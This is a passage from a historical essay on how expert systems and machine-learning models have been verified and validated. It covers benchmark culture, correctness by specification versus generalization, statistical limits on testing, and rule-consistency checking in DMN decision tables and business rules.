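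Comparing the two sets of rules, Edwards also noticed that they contradicted each other about the disease phyllosticta leaf spot. The experts' rule required at least normal rainfall, and the learned rule required at most normal rainfall. Edwards first changed the experts' rule to fit the data, then changed the data to fit the rule. Both times, 50 percent of the cases came out right, so the score could not settle which rainfall condition was correct.

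### A common task and a common score

In 1987 David Aha, then a graduate student, set up the UCI repository, an archive at the University of California, Irvine, from which anyone could download data sets. The same year, DARPA held a contest between two speech-recognition programs. These two events did much to establish how machine-learning researchers would judge their results.

Koch and Peterson (2024) describe how the contest began in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, a history based partly on 45 interviews. Speech recognition had a poor reputation with American funders. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, had compared its appeal to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. In 1985 Allen Sears, a program manager at DARPA with a small budget, proposed a way to see immediately what the agency was getting for its money. Researchers would compete to transcribe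 recordings that their programs had not processed before, and whoever got the most words right would win the grant. All competitors would have to share their methods.

Sears's colleague Charles Wayne ran the first contest, between a rule-based program from Carnegie Mellon University and a hidden Markov model from the company BBN. The BBN model used probabilities estimated from recordings to work out the most likely words. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". BBN won narrowly, which might have been luck, but the following year five more teams entered and the statistical approach won decisively.

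Researchers came to call this arrangement the common task framework. It has three parts: a public set of training examples with correct answers, competitors who try to predict those answers, and a referee who scores each entry on test data that the competitors cannot see. DARPA hired the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as referee for its work on machine translation, and later used the framework for identifying speakers, matching fingerprints and searching documents. Mark Liberman, a linguist who had worked at Bell Labs, recalled a colleague's complaint that working under the framework was "like being in first grade again". Liberman also observed that error rates on a common task tended to fall by a steady percentage each year, mostly through many small improvements.

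Specialists had judged MYCIN's advice on meningitis without knowing which advice came from the program, so Koch and Peterson overstate when they write that AI before this time "never developed rigorous mechanisms of evaluation". But the MYCIN study was a single comparison that took experts a lot of time, and nobody else could rerun it with a new program. A team that entered DARPA's contest could find out within days whether a recent change to its program had helped.

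The UCI repository had no referee, so researchers downloaded the whole data set, answers included, and were trusted to train only on the training part. Hardt points out that statisticians would have locked the test set away, whereas machine learning researchers put it on the internet and reused it repeatedly. Anyone who tries enough variations of a program on the same test cases will eventually find one that does well by chance. Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", because they worked much better in practice than this reasoning suggests.

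Some researchers wanted evaluations to include more than a score. In *Machine learning as an experimental science*, Langley (1988) argued that the inventor of a working algorithm should also try to establish when it works well and why, by varying one condition at a time as in any other experiment. As a journal editor, Langley asked for theoretical and psychological evaluation as well as test results. Many papers of the period included a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of training examples and so shows how much data a method needs.

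In *Machine Learning as an Experimental Science (Revisited)*, Drummond claims that the field took up Langley's call for testing and ignored most of his other advice. A typical paper came to contain many tables of results followed by a statistical test. Of 152 papers at the 2011 International Conference on Machine Learning, 148 included experiments, and 34 of those used only UCI data, synthetic data or both. Koch and Peterson find that tables of accuracy have largely replaced the learning curve.

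ImageNet, a contest that ran from 2010 to 2017, made benchmarks famous. Programs competed to name the objects in photographs, using a set of 1.3 million labeled images, far more than academic researchers had ever had. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won with an error rate more than 10 percentage points lower than any competitor's. Its design closely resembled that of a network from 1989, but it had 60 million adjustable numbers instead of about 10,000, and its developers trained it on graphics cards. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) describes the shift that followed as largely unexpected, since most machine learning researchers had regarded deep neural networks as impractical and theoretically inelegant. If those researchers had judged AlexNet by reading its design, as reviewers do, they might well have rejected it.

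### What a score leaves out

A benchmark ranks models by their average score on a fixed set of cases. Suppose two models recommend drugs for 10,000 test patients, of whom 20 are allergic to the usual drug. Model A is right for 9,200 patients, including all 20 with the allergy. Model B is right for 9,230 but recommends the usual drug to all 20 allergic patients. Model B ranks higher, with 92.3 percent against 92.0. A hospital with a minimum requirement of the kind Rushby proposed would reject B whatever its average. The organizers of a benchmark could score allergic patients separately, but someone would first have to decide that allergies mattered, which amounts to writing a requirement.

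The table also compares models with each other rather than with anyone's needs. O'Keefe and O'Leary wanted systems judged against an acceptable range of performance. By that standard, the best model may still be unacceptable, or the tenth best may be good enough and much cheaper to run. Netflix paid $1 million for the winning entry in a contest to predict its customers' tastes in films, but never deployed the algorithm.

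The data in a benchmark are fixed and only the answers are scored, so a model gets no credit for giving reasons or for being easy to correct when a hospital changes the drugs it uses. In 1985, Michie counted a program as an expert system only if it could explain its advice in terms an expert could follow, and he treated this ability as part of what the customer had ordered.

Koch and Peterson argue that judging by accuracy alone eventually narrowed the whole field. They counted papers on different methods in a collection of 90,000 from 14 leading conferences between 1993 and 2018. Several families of methods had coexisted until about 2012, including some that were easier to interpret or needed less data. From 2013, the number of papers on neural networks grew very rapidly while the number on other methods stayed flat. Koch and Peterson attribute this partly to career incentives, because the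 safest way to get a paper accepted was to make a slight improvement to the current best model.

Koch and Peterson's counts fit that account, but they would look the same if the other methods had been worse at the tasks people wanted done. Koch and Peterson themselves give much of the credit to graphics cards, large data sets and money from Google and Facebook. The interviews add testimony that researchers felt the pressure. An unnamed scientist at Apple called adding more data and computation "the path of least resistance" because it guaranteed some improvement, unlike a new idea.

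### Did benchmarks drive out other checks?

Benchmarks seem to have filled a gap in machine learning rather than driven out the methods of verification and validation. There is little sign that the field was using those methods or even considering them, and testing of any kind was not a priority in its early years. The DARPA contests began within a year of the first AAAI workshop on verification and validation, and DARPA paid for both kinds of work.

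Benchmarks also did some of the work of expert-system validation, and often did it better by the standards O'Keefe and O'Leary set. The builders of MYCIN and R1 had tested them on 10 or 15 cases at a time, whereas the soybean team had 340 test cases in 1980. Entrants in a common task did not choose their own cases or mark their own answers, and a rival could repeat the measurement. Testers can also put a statistical bound on the error if they have a large enough random sample of cases, but not if they have only a few hand-picked ones.

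There was also no obvious substitute. Dietterich (1997), in *Fundamental Experimental Research in Machine Learning*, argues that a learning algorithm works well when its assumptions match the structure of the world, and that mathematics cannot establish whether they do, so the algorithm has to be tried on data.

Rule checkers could have helped for a while, since many learned models of the 1980s and early 1990s were sets of rules or decision trees. They would probably have found fewer problems than they did in handwritten rules. A decision tree sends each case down only one branch, so its rules cannot conflict. The soybean rules overlapped, giving more than two alternative diagnoses per case on average, but the system was designed for this and ranked the candidates. A tool that reported every overlap as a conflict would have produced pages of warnings about normal behavior. Edwards found that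 the consistency check belonged on the data.

The rise of benchmarks better explains the loss of methods that never depended on rules, such as Rushby's minimum requirements and SAIC's scenarios for nuclear plants. Neither produces a ranking. A researcher who spent six months establishing that a model never broke some safety limit would have had no benchmark score to report, and according to Koch and Peterson, a paper had come to need a leading score to be published at the main conferences. Researchers eventually wrote test suites for particular behaviors, but well after benchmarks had become the standard way to judge a model.

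People also began to quote benchmark scores as evidence that a model was fit for use, a purpose the scores were poorly suited to. Researchers use benchmarks to compare algorithms, and for this it hardly matters if the data are a little unrealistic, because every algorithm is tested on the same data. Edwards decided on these grounds not to repeat all the soybean analyses with corrected data, and was right for the purpose of comparing algorithms. But someone deciding whether to give the system to farmers would need the corrected figures, and would need to know about the false diagnoses of brown stem rot.

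Researchers depended on scores partly because of the models themselves. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a later paper by Koch and Peterson, argues that deep learning and benchmarking reinforced each other, because large networks did well on accuracy and were harder to judge in any other way, since nobody could readily see how they worked. On this account, benchmark culture is only partly a separate cause. It discouraged people from writing requirements, which they could have done for any model, but inspecting a model's reasoning would have become much harder even without it.

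Criticism of benchmarks now comes from inside the field as well. In 2021 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, gave a best paper award to a study by Koch, Emily Denton, Alex Hanna and Jacob Foster of how researchers reuse data sets, as AIhub's *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022) reported. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems with benchmarks across several disciplines, discusses Koch and Peterson's argument that current tests favor deep learning because its scores rise reliably with scale.

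*The Benchmarking Epistemology* draws on validity theory, which psychologists use to decide what they can justifiably conclude about a person from a test score. Applying the theory to the soybean experiment would separate the claim that the learned rules scored 97.6 percent on 340 cases from the claim that they can diagnose soybean diseases. The second claim needs further evidence, for example that the 15 diseases are the ones farmers will encounter and that farmers describe symptoms as accurately as pathologists do. Under the 1995 nuclear guidelines, these would have been questions for validation.

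## Correct by specification or correct on unseen cases

A set of rules can score 97.6 percent on test cases and still contain a contradiction, because the score measures correctness on unseen cases, not correctness by specification. According to the last of the five explanations, learned models can be correct only on unseen cases, so methods for checking correctness by specification were of no use in machine learning.

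### Two definitions

A program is correct by specification if it satisfies a stated property on every permitted input. Goodloe, in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, a NASA paper, defines this with two logical statements: if the first is true when the program starts, the program must finish in a state where the second is true. For a program *f* that turns an input *x* into an answer *f*(*x*), the definition becomes:

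for every permitted *x*, the property φ(*x*, *f*(*x*)) is true

For the four dose rules in the ONCOCIN example, the property might be that the rules give exactly one dose. Six of the eight rows in the table satisfy it. The other two make the rule base incorrect, even if patients who match those rows rarely come to the clinic.

A program is correct by generalization if its error rate is probably low on cases like the ones it will handle. "Like" has an exact meaning here, which is that the cases come at random from a fixed distribution *D* that sets how often each kind occurs. If err(*g*) is the probability that program *g* gives a wrong answer on a case from *D*, the requirement is:

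Pr[err(*g*) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ

The limit ε is the highest error rate that users will tolerate, and δ is the allowed chance that the program exceeds it because the sample of cases was unrepresentative. With both at 0.01, there is at least a 99 percent chance that the program is wrong on at most 1 percent of cases.

*A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) turned this idea into a definition of learning, which other researchers later named "probably approximately correct". A class of programs is learnable if a single procedure can approximate any program in the class from examples, in a feasible amount of time and whatever the distribution of those examples. Valiant used one number, *h*, for both limits, setting ε and δ each to 1/*h*. In the main version, the learned program may give false negatives but not false positives.

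One of Valiant's procedures works by elimination. Suppose each patient's record has ten yes-or-no findings, and some combination of them identifies a particular infection. A rule could require each finding to be present or absent, which gives 20 possible conditions. The procedure starts with a rule that requires all 20. It then goes through records of patients who have the infection and strikes out every condition that any of them violates. It never strikes out a necessary condition, so the rule never becomes too lenient. By Valiant's formula, 2*h*(*S* + ln *h*) records are enough, where *S* is the number of conditions the procedure might have to strike out. For *h* = 100 and *S* = 20, that is about 4,900 records.

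The finished rule may still contain an unnecessary condition. If one of the findings is a penicillin allergy and nobody in the sample had one, the rule will require that a patient not have the allergy, and it will miss every infected patient who does. Valiant's criterion permits this as long as allergic patients make up no more than 1 percent of those with the infection.

This learned rule is as explicit as anything in MYCIN, which Valiant mentions as evidence that simple logic can hold useful knowledge. The two definitions therefore differ in which inputs count, not in the kind of program they apply to. Valiant calls a program's behavior on unnatural inputs "irrelevant", so nobody has to describe every possible world in advance. The ONCOCIN checker treated all combinations of values equally, so its checks could include pregnant men. Under Valiant's definition, such patients have a probability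 of zero and don't affect whether a program is correct.

### One program, two verdicts

A rule base whose only fault is a conflict on an input that occurs once in 1,000 cases is incorrect by specification. Yet its error rate on unseen cases is at most 0.1 percent, well within a limit of 1 percent. A random test of 1,000 cases has a 37 percent chance of not including that input (0.999^1,000), and testers would need about 3,000 cases for a 95 percent chance of including it. A tool such as COVER compares the rules themselves, so it can find a rare conflict as easily as a common one.

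A classifier that is right 99 percent of the time meets the same limit, but its accuracy gives no assurance about any particular patient. Its errors might be scattered at random, or it might be wrong about everyone with a condition that affects 1 percent of patients.

A program can also meet its specification but fail on unseen cases. If the specification is never to recommend a drug the patient is allergic to, a program that always answers "consult a specialist" meets it on every input but is useless as an adviser.

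### What 1,000 test cases can establish

In 1963 the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published an inequality that shows how far a measured accuracy can be from the true one. With *n* independent test cases, the chance that the two differ by *t* or more is at most 2*e*^(−2*nt*²). Setting this chance to 5 percent and solving for *t* gives:

*t* = √(ln 40 / 2*n*)

For 1,000 cases, *t* is √(3.689 / 2,000), or about 0.043. A model that gets 99 percent of them right might therefore be right only 94.7 percent of the time in use.

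| Test cases | Margin of error at 95% confidence, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 10 (the MYCIN meningitis study) | 43 |
| 340 (the soybean study) | 7.4 |
| 1,000 | 4.3 |
| 18,445 | 1 |
| About 1.8 million | 0.1 |

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any true accuracy, so it gives a wider range than necessary when errors are rare. If a model makes 10 errors in 1,000 cases, an exact calculation puts its true error rate between about 0.5 and 1.8 percent. Both calculations assume that the testers drew the cases independently from the distribution the model will be used on, and that nobody used those cases to choose or improve the model.

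It is hard to guarantee that test conditions match the conditions of use. Rushby gives the example of a text editor with a 97 percent chance of running for eight hours without failure when a secretary uses it, but only 83 percent when a hacker does. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, wrote that it was not yet possible to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another, because nobody knew how to measure the difference between the environments.

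Random sampling also conflicts with the advice to look for difficult cases. Testing R1 on difficult orders would have exposed more of its faults but would not have shown how often it failed in ordinary use.

### Failure rates too low to test

A program with a complete specification can need statistics too. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, point out that software does not wear out, so it is either correct or incorrect by its specification from the start. It still appears to fail at random because the inputs from its surroundings are random.

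One example is a flight system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in 10 billion hours. Testing a single copy until its first failure would take 1.14 million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years, and one failure would still be too few for a reliable estimate.

Correcting faults as they appear does not solve the problem, because the most frequent ones appear first and the rest become harder and harder to find. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the early faults in six programs and found that, to reach the target, testers would have to remove a last fault that would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear, depending on the program.

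Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion by asking what a period without failures should lead someone to believe. If testers start with no opinion about a program and it runs for *t*₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours is:

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure, and a 10 percent chance of running another 9,000. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours would require a billion hours of failure-free testing. A good record with earlier projects helps only a little. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, the same kind of calculation gives it an 11 in 12 chance of succeeding next time, but a flight system needs near certainty. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, an international standard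 for safety-related systems, recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Butler and Finelli found one exception, for slow systems, which receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If a program receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to the same target takes only 1.32 years. Many advisory expert systems were slow in this sense. But the testing would require more than 400 million cases, and someone would have to decide whether each answer was right.

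For failures this rare, engineers need another source of confidence, such as a proof or an independent check on every output. Both require a statement of what the program must do or never do. A proof also has limits, because it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. This is true whether people wrote the program or a training procedure produced it, so a learned autopilot needs a specification as much as any other.

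### Models with the same score

Even a precise estimate of a model's accuracy may not establish how it will behave. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that perform equally well on held-out cases. The paper describes a held-out test as a contract covering a model's average performance on future cases from the same distribution, so two models can both fulfill it and differ widely on other cases.

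To show this, they trained 50 neural networks on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. They then tested all 50 on ordinary photographs, distorted photographs, and ObjectNet, a collection of familiar objects in unusual settings.

| Test | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between networks, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
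| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 |

The networks' scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones, and their scores on ordinary photographs did little to predict which would do best on pixelated ones. On ObjectNet, the scores varied only about twice as much as on ordinary photographs, so the effect depends heavily on how the images differ.

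When networks with identical training behave differently, the training data did not contain enough information to determine how they should behave. Misleading training data is a different problem. In one earlier study, a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink marks that surgeons had drawn around suspicious ones. Every network trained on those pictures would have been exposed to the same misleading pattern.

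D'Amour and colleagues found similar differences in medical models. Ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease varied more in performance on photographs from a camera type absent from their training than on the standard test. Ten models for skin conditions also varied in performance across skin types, but the variation looked systematic for only one of the four types examined, and they present that result as exploratory.

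Later studies found different amounts of variation between training runs. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared 50 runs of small language models and found their training highly consistent, apart from some outliers. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that separate runs of larger models converged again late in training, while runs of smaller models never did. Convergence was also less reliable on rare words than on common ones. This could matter in specialist work, where the rare words may be the names of diseases and drugs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between training runs was about twice the sampling error that researchers usually report.

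Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, simulated how variation between random seeds affects comparisons between medical-imaging models. If each model's score varies by 1 percentage point between seeds, a 1-point lead is poor evidence that one method is better. A larger test set reduces sampling error, but the difference between the two scores still varies by √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4 points. In the simulation, researchers needed a lead of more than about 3 points to claim that one method was better. The 1-point figure comes from studies with a few hundred cases, and Sanchez and colleagues expect less variation in larger studies.

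D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests for the behavior an application requires. A tester can score each group of patients separately, change the conditions, or alter one input at a time, as O'Keefe and O'Leary had suggested for expert systems. MYCIN's developers had similarly varied the numerical weights on its rules and found that the exact values made little difference.

Such tests need someone to say how the model should behave. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) concludes that reducing error on the training data cannot guarantee good performance on data of a different kind, and that designers need more information about the task. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) draws that information from clinicians and examines what happens when a prostate cancer model violates their expectations, which form a partial specification when listed.

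The same gap appears when developers write instructions for a language model. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, tested 60 plausible requirements on models from 2024 and early 2025. In 41 percent of cases, the models almost always met a requirement that the instructions did not mention. But when a new version of a model came out, large drops in performance were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones.

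### Did expert systems have specifications?

Goodloe makes the best case that verification and validation was lost because correctness means something different in machine learning. Engineers assure an aircraft's software by checking it against "actionable specifications", requirements precise enough to test or prove. A developer may have many gigabytes of bird photographs, but nobody knows how to write a specification of a hummingbird. People often choose machine learning because they can't write such a specification.

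They chose expert systems for much the same reason, as Lydiard had observed. Rushby wrote that "generally there aren't any" requirements or specifications for AI software. Expert systems therefore mostly lacked specifications, as learned models do. An expert system for identifying birds, for example, would have had no better definition of a hummingbird than a neural network has.

Builders of expert systems also judged them statistically. O'Keefe and O'Leary cite a survey of developers in which running test cases appeared to be the main systematic way to validate a system. Rushby recommended measuring a system's skill by the area under a curve that plots how many real cases it detects against how many false alarms it raises. D'Amour and colleagues used the same measure for their models of eye disease.

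Whether a specification exists depends more on the task than on the technique. Goodloe's example is ACAS Xu, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and advises them how to avoid it. Engineers know how to build such a system conventionally, so they can also write precise requirements for a learned version. A camera system that has to recognize whatever is in front of it has no such requirements.

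Rule bases had the advantage that a checker could find a contradiction without any specification of the task. Most classifiers return exactly one answer for every input, so they can have neither a conflict nor a deficiency in the old sense. A bird classifier, for example, will name a species for a photograph of a teapot. The old checks don't apply to such a model because it has no separate rules to compare. The new sense of correctness doesn't itself prevent these checks, since Valiant's learned rules are correct in that sense and a rule checker could still have been applied to them.

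### Methods that need rules and methods that do not

| Method | Needs explicit rules? | Use with a learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Checks for redundancy, conflict, circularity and deficiency | Yes | Only if the model consists of rules or someone extracts rules from it |
| Expert review of individual rules | Yes | The same |
| Counting the rules that tests trigger | Yes | Testers can count active units in a network instead, but the count means less |
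| Minimum requirements | No | Check the model's outputs |
| Independent testing | No | Have outsiders judge the answers |
| Case selection | No | Include rare and borderline cases as well as a random sample |
| Regression tests | No | Rerun old cases after each retraining |
| Maintenance plans | No | Make someone responsible for new data and new versions |

The change from correctness by specification to correctness on unseen cases explains, at most, the loss of the first three methods, and the absence of rules explains that loss better. The other five methods work with any program that gives answers. A good held-out score does not make them unnecessary when the conditions of use can change, as the 50 ImageNet networks show, though researchers may have thought it did.

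O'Keefe and O'Leary argue that developers should not be the only people who check their own system, because they run short of time and want it to succeed. They recommend testing by experts from outside both the project and the organization paying for it. A company that trains a neural network has the same incentives.

Regression tests are probably more important for learned models than they were for expert systems, because retraining a network may change any of its answers, while editing a rule can affect only the conclusions that depend on it. But developers have to retire test cases when the right answers change, a problem O'Keefe and O'Leary warned about for organizations that revise their procedures.

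Someone has to do this work for as long as the system is in use. O'Keefe and O'Leary describe a survey in which at least one company employed a knowledge base manager, who made sure every addition to an expert system was verified and validated. They expected such a manager to know less about the software than its developers did, and possibly more about the subject.

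## Rule checking in decision tables, business rules and ontologies

Banks, insurers and government agencies still write rules to decide on loans, claims and benefits, and hospitals rely on medical vocabularies that contain hundreds of thousands of logical definitions. Programs that compare rules are therefore still useful. People who had worked on expert systems brought some of the checks on these rules and definitions directly from that field. Other checks developed separately and only resemble the older ones.

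### From PROLOGA to an industry standard

A decision table sets out rules in a grid, usually with one rule per row and one condition per column. Programmers adopted them in the 1960s, long before anyone built a checker for expert systems. In *The History of Modeling Decisions using Tables (Part 3)*, Vanthienen recalls that a 1982 committee report advised against hiding combinations of conditions in a final "else" rule.

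PROLOGA, the program that Vanthienen showed in Oslo in 1999, belonged to this tradition. It guided the user in building a table in which each combination of values fell under exactly one rule, so conflicts and missing rules never arose. It could then shorten the table by merging rules. For example, if applicants under 25 get the same risk rating whether their medical history is good or bad, one rule that ignores medical history can replace two.

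According to Coenen, Vanthienen also pointed out in Oslo that researchers often overlooked the difference between single-hit tables, which give one answer per case, and multiple-hit tables, which may give several. Overlapping rules are normal in a multiple-hit table but suspicious in a single-hit one.

In 2010, a committee of the Object Management Group (OMG), an industry body that sets software standards, was preparing a standard for describing business decisions. Von Halle reports in *OMG Seeking Decision Model Notation Standard* that Vanthienen explained to the committee how decision tables can be checked for completeness and for a single outcome per case. Vanthienen also presented a survey in which people preferred tables to decision trees, and both to rules written as text.

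Vanthienen then joined the core team that wrote the standard, Decision Model and Notation (DMN), which OMG first published in 2015 and is still developing. OMG's *Decision Model and Notation* (2026) dates both version 1.6 and a beta of version 1.7 to September 2026, and lists KU Leuven, Vanthienen's university, as a contributor from 2013 to 2026.

DMN's descent from expert-system checking is documented, since Vanthienen presented a checking tool at EUROVAV and helped write the DMN standard. It is harder to say how much of DMN came from that work, because decision tables had their own history and Vanthienen had worked on both.

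### Hit policies

In DMN, whoever writes a decision table chooses a hit policy, which determines what happens when several rules match the same case. OMG's *Decision Model and Notation* (2016) defines four policies that return a single answer. The table below gives each definition and the fault a checker would look for under that policy.

| Hit policy | If several rules match | Fault to look for |
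|---|---|---|
| Unique (the default) | This must not happen | Any overlap |
| Any | They must all give the same answer | Overlapping rules with different answers |
| Priority | The answer ranked highest on a declared list wins | A rule that can never win |
| First | The earliest rule in the table wins | A rule that earlier rules cover completely |

In one of OMG's examples, one rule gives a medium risk rating to everyone with a bad medical history, and another gives a high rating to those of them over 60. Both rules match a 70-year-old with a bad history. Under the Priority policy, with "high" ranked above "medium", the rating is high. Three other policies return all the matching answers or combine them. In another example, an employee aged 58 with 31 years of service matches three holiday rules and gets 22 + 5 + 3 = 30 days.

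ONCOCIN in effect used the First policy. OMG permits this policy but does not consider it good practice, because the table's meaning then depends on the order of its rules, which makes the table hard to check by hand.

Hit policies remove one source of the harmless warnings that Preece described. A DMN author has to declare any reliance on rule order, so a checker can avoid flagging intended overlaps.

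The 2016 edition of the standard contains the kinds of fault that these checks look for. In one passage a rule matches only if every input satisfies it, while in another a rule is applicable if at least one input does. An example table on student aid also seems to be missing a rule, although a college might intend this. The table offers some campus work to every student with a grade average of 3.0 or below, but nothing to a student with a higher average who is outside the honor society and has fewer than two activities.

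### A loan table with one overlap and one gap

*Semantics and Analysis of DMN Decision Tables* (Calvanese, Dumas and colleagues, 2016) gives exact logical definitions for single-hit tables and a geometric method of checking them. In an invented example, a bank considers applicants with incomes under $100,000 and loans under $50,000. Amounts are in thousands of dollars, and each range excludes its upper limit.

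| Rule | Annual income | Loan | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 to 40 | 0 to 20 | Refer to a loan officer |
| B | 0 to 40 | 20 to 50 | Refuse |
| C | 30 to 100 | 0 to 20 | Approve |
| D | 50 to 100 | 20 to 50 | Refer to a loan officer |

On a chart with income along the bottom and loan size up the side, each rule covers a rectangle. Two rules overlap if their rectangles do, and any area outside all the rectangles is a gap.

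To find overlaps, the program moves an imaginary vertical line from left to right and keeps a list of the rules the line is crossing. Whenever the line reaches the right-hand edge of a rule, the program compares the loan ranges of all the rules on the list. At an income of 40, the list contains A, B and C. Rules A and C overlap because both cover loans from 0 to 20, while B's loan range starts where theirs ends. The program then removes A and B from the list, adds D at 50, and finds no overlap between C and D.

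To find gaps, the program cuts the chart into vertical strips wherever a rule starts or ends, then looks in each strip for loan sizes that no rule covers.

| Income | Rules in the strip | Loans with no rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 30 | A, B | None |
| 30 to 40 | A, B, C | None |
| 40 to 50 | C | 20 to 50 |
| 50 to 100 | C, D | None |

An applicant who earns $35,000 and wants $10,000 therefore matches both "refer" and "approve", which is an error under Unique or Any. One who earns $45,000 and wants $30,000 gets no decision. The bank could repair both faults by starting C and D at $40,000. The table would also pass the checks if the bank moved every income boundary to $30,000, so the bank still has to decide which boundary it intended.

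With more columns, each rule becomes a box in more dimensions, and the program repeats the procedure for each column. PROLOGA could not handle numbers this way, so its users first had to divide them into separate ranges. In this example, they would need four income ranges and two loan ranges, which make eight cells. With many columns and overlapping ranges, the number of cells can grow exponentially.

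Calvanese and colleagues took the problem from earlier work on decision tables, and they cite PROLOGA as an example. They adapted their faster algorithm from one that spatial databases use to find objects that overlap on a map.

They built test tables from records of 235,629 loans from LendingClub, an online lender. They trained decision trees to predict each loan's credit grade and turned every branch into a rule, which gave nine tables of about 500 to 1,500 rules. Tables made from decision trees have no overlaps or gaps, so the researchers introduced faults by widening or narrowing a range in 10 percent of the rules. The slowest table took 31 seconds to check for overlaps and 18 seconds for gaps on one core of a laptop processor. KB-Reducer had been far slower on smaller rule bases, but it ran on 1980s computers and followed chains of rules, which do not occur within a single table.

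The researchers also imitated the output of Signavio's commercial checker, which reported the same overlap many times. For a table of 1,492 rules, it would have produced 23,115 overlap reports. Their own method produced 812, which is far better but still more than five for each altered rule. Because the faults were artificial, the experiment shows how fast the method is but not how often real business tables contain such faults.

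### Chains between tables

Most business decisions need several tables, with the output of one feeding into another. Suppose one table classifies customers as either "regular" or "gold", and a second table has a discount rule for "silver" customers. The silver rule can never apply, but checking the second table alone would not reveal this.

KB-Reducer and COVER could find faults along chains of rules, and by 1998 Vanthienen and colleagues had published a method for finding faults across PROLOGA's tables. Yet in *Context-Aware Verification of DMN* (2022), Vandevelde, Callewaert and Vennekens found that most DMN tools still checked each table in isolation. They built a tool that checks each table against the other tables and background knowledge about the subject. *Semantic DMN* (Calvanese, Dumas and colleagues, 2017) had also proposed combining tables with background knowledge, which serves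 much the same purpose as the declared constraints in EVA and KB-Reducer.

Industry adopted the simpler check but mostly not the harder one, even though the harder one had a published method and the backing of the same university. People working on DMN can still find the older literature. Blatt's thesis on a prototype checker, for example, reviewed existing classifications of errors, beginning with the one Vanthienen and colleagues published in 1998.

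### Business rules

Silvie Spreeuwenberg and Rik Gerrits of LibRT, a Dutch company, brought research to industry more directly. In Oslo they presented an alpha version of a checker for Aion, a commercial tool for building rule-based systems. *Validation and verification of knowledge-based systems* (Coenen, Bench-Capon and colleagues, 2000) explains that the checker ran on Aion's own inference engine, so, unlike KB-Reducer, it could not use a different logic from the finished system.

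By 2004 LibRT was selling a checker called VALENS, which could run inside Aion, on its own, or as part of other products. *A Step out of the Ivory Tower* (Knauf, Spreeuwenberg and colleagues, 2004) lists checks for consistency, redundancy, completeness, unused conclusions and unreachable goals, all of which would have been familiar to users of CHECK or COVER.

The customers called their material business rules. Spreeuwenberg's *Using Verification and Validation Techniques for High Quality Business Rules* gives the example of a car that needs servicing every three months or 5,000 miles, whichever comes first. A programmer might translate this into two rules, one for a car at exactly three months and one for a car at exactly 5,000 miles. A person would understand what was meant, but the program would have no rule for a car last serviced four months ago, an omission that a completeness check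 finds at once.

Spreeuwenberg describes two uses of the rule checker VALENS at insurance companies. One company had its policy conditions translated into formal rules. VALENS found a lot of redundancy in the rules because the original text defined some terms more than once and in different ways. The company then rewrote the text.

The other company, Postbank, had just finished a rule base and was about to test it, allowing a rare comparison between checking and testing. VALENS found many redundant and obsolete rules, some of them intentional, but no real errors. Testing then found no errors that VALENS could have caught. This was a single system, and Spreeuwenberg's company sold the tool, but a vendor has little reason to invent such a modest result. The result suggests that the main benefit of checking a carefully built rule base may be easier maintenance.

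The team next set out to add validation. Rainer Knauf, a German researcher, had a method for generating test cases on either side of each value at which the system's answer should change. In the loan table, these would be incomes just below and just above 40. When the team connected the method to VALENS, they found that the research had dealt with simpler rules than companies wrote. It treated each output as a statement that was true or false, whereas a business rule might set an attribute with many possible values. Rules that called other functions had to be rewritten first, and the team had not yet handled rules that calculated their output from the inputs. As far as the team knew, nobody had applied such validation methods to business rules before.

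Rule checking is now an ordinary product feature. Apache KIE, the project behind the open-source rule engine Drools, advertises automatic detection of gaps and overlaps in DMN tables. The software company Red Hat listed more checks for Drools in a development plan, *DMN Validation Decision Table Analysis*, which also covers rules that could be combined and rules that can never be selected under the Priority hit policy. These closely resemble the redundant and subsumed rules that Suwa and colleagues looked for in ONCOCIN, although nothing in the plan indicates where Red Hat's developers got the idea.

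According to Trisotech's *Model Validation*, the company's table analysis covers only decision tables that use the Unique, Any or Priority hit policy. It therefore skips First tables, which OMG considers hard to check by hand.

### Classes that can have no members

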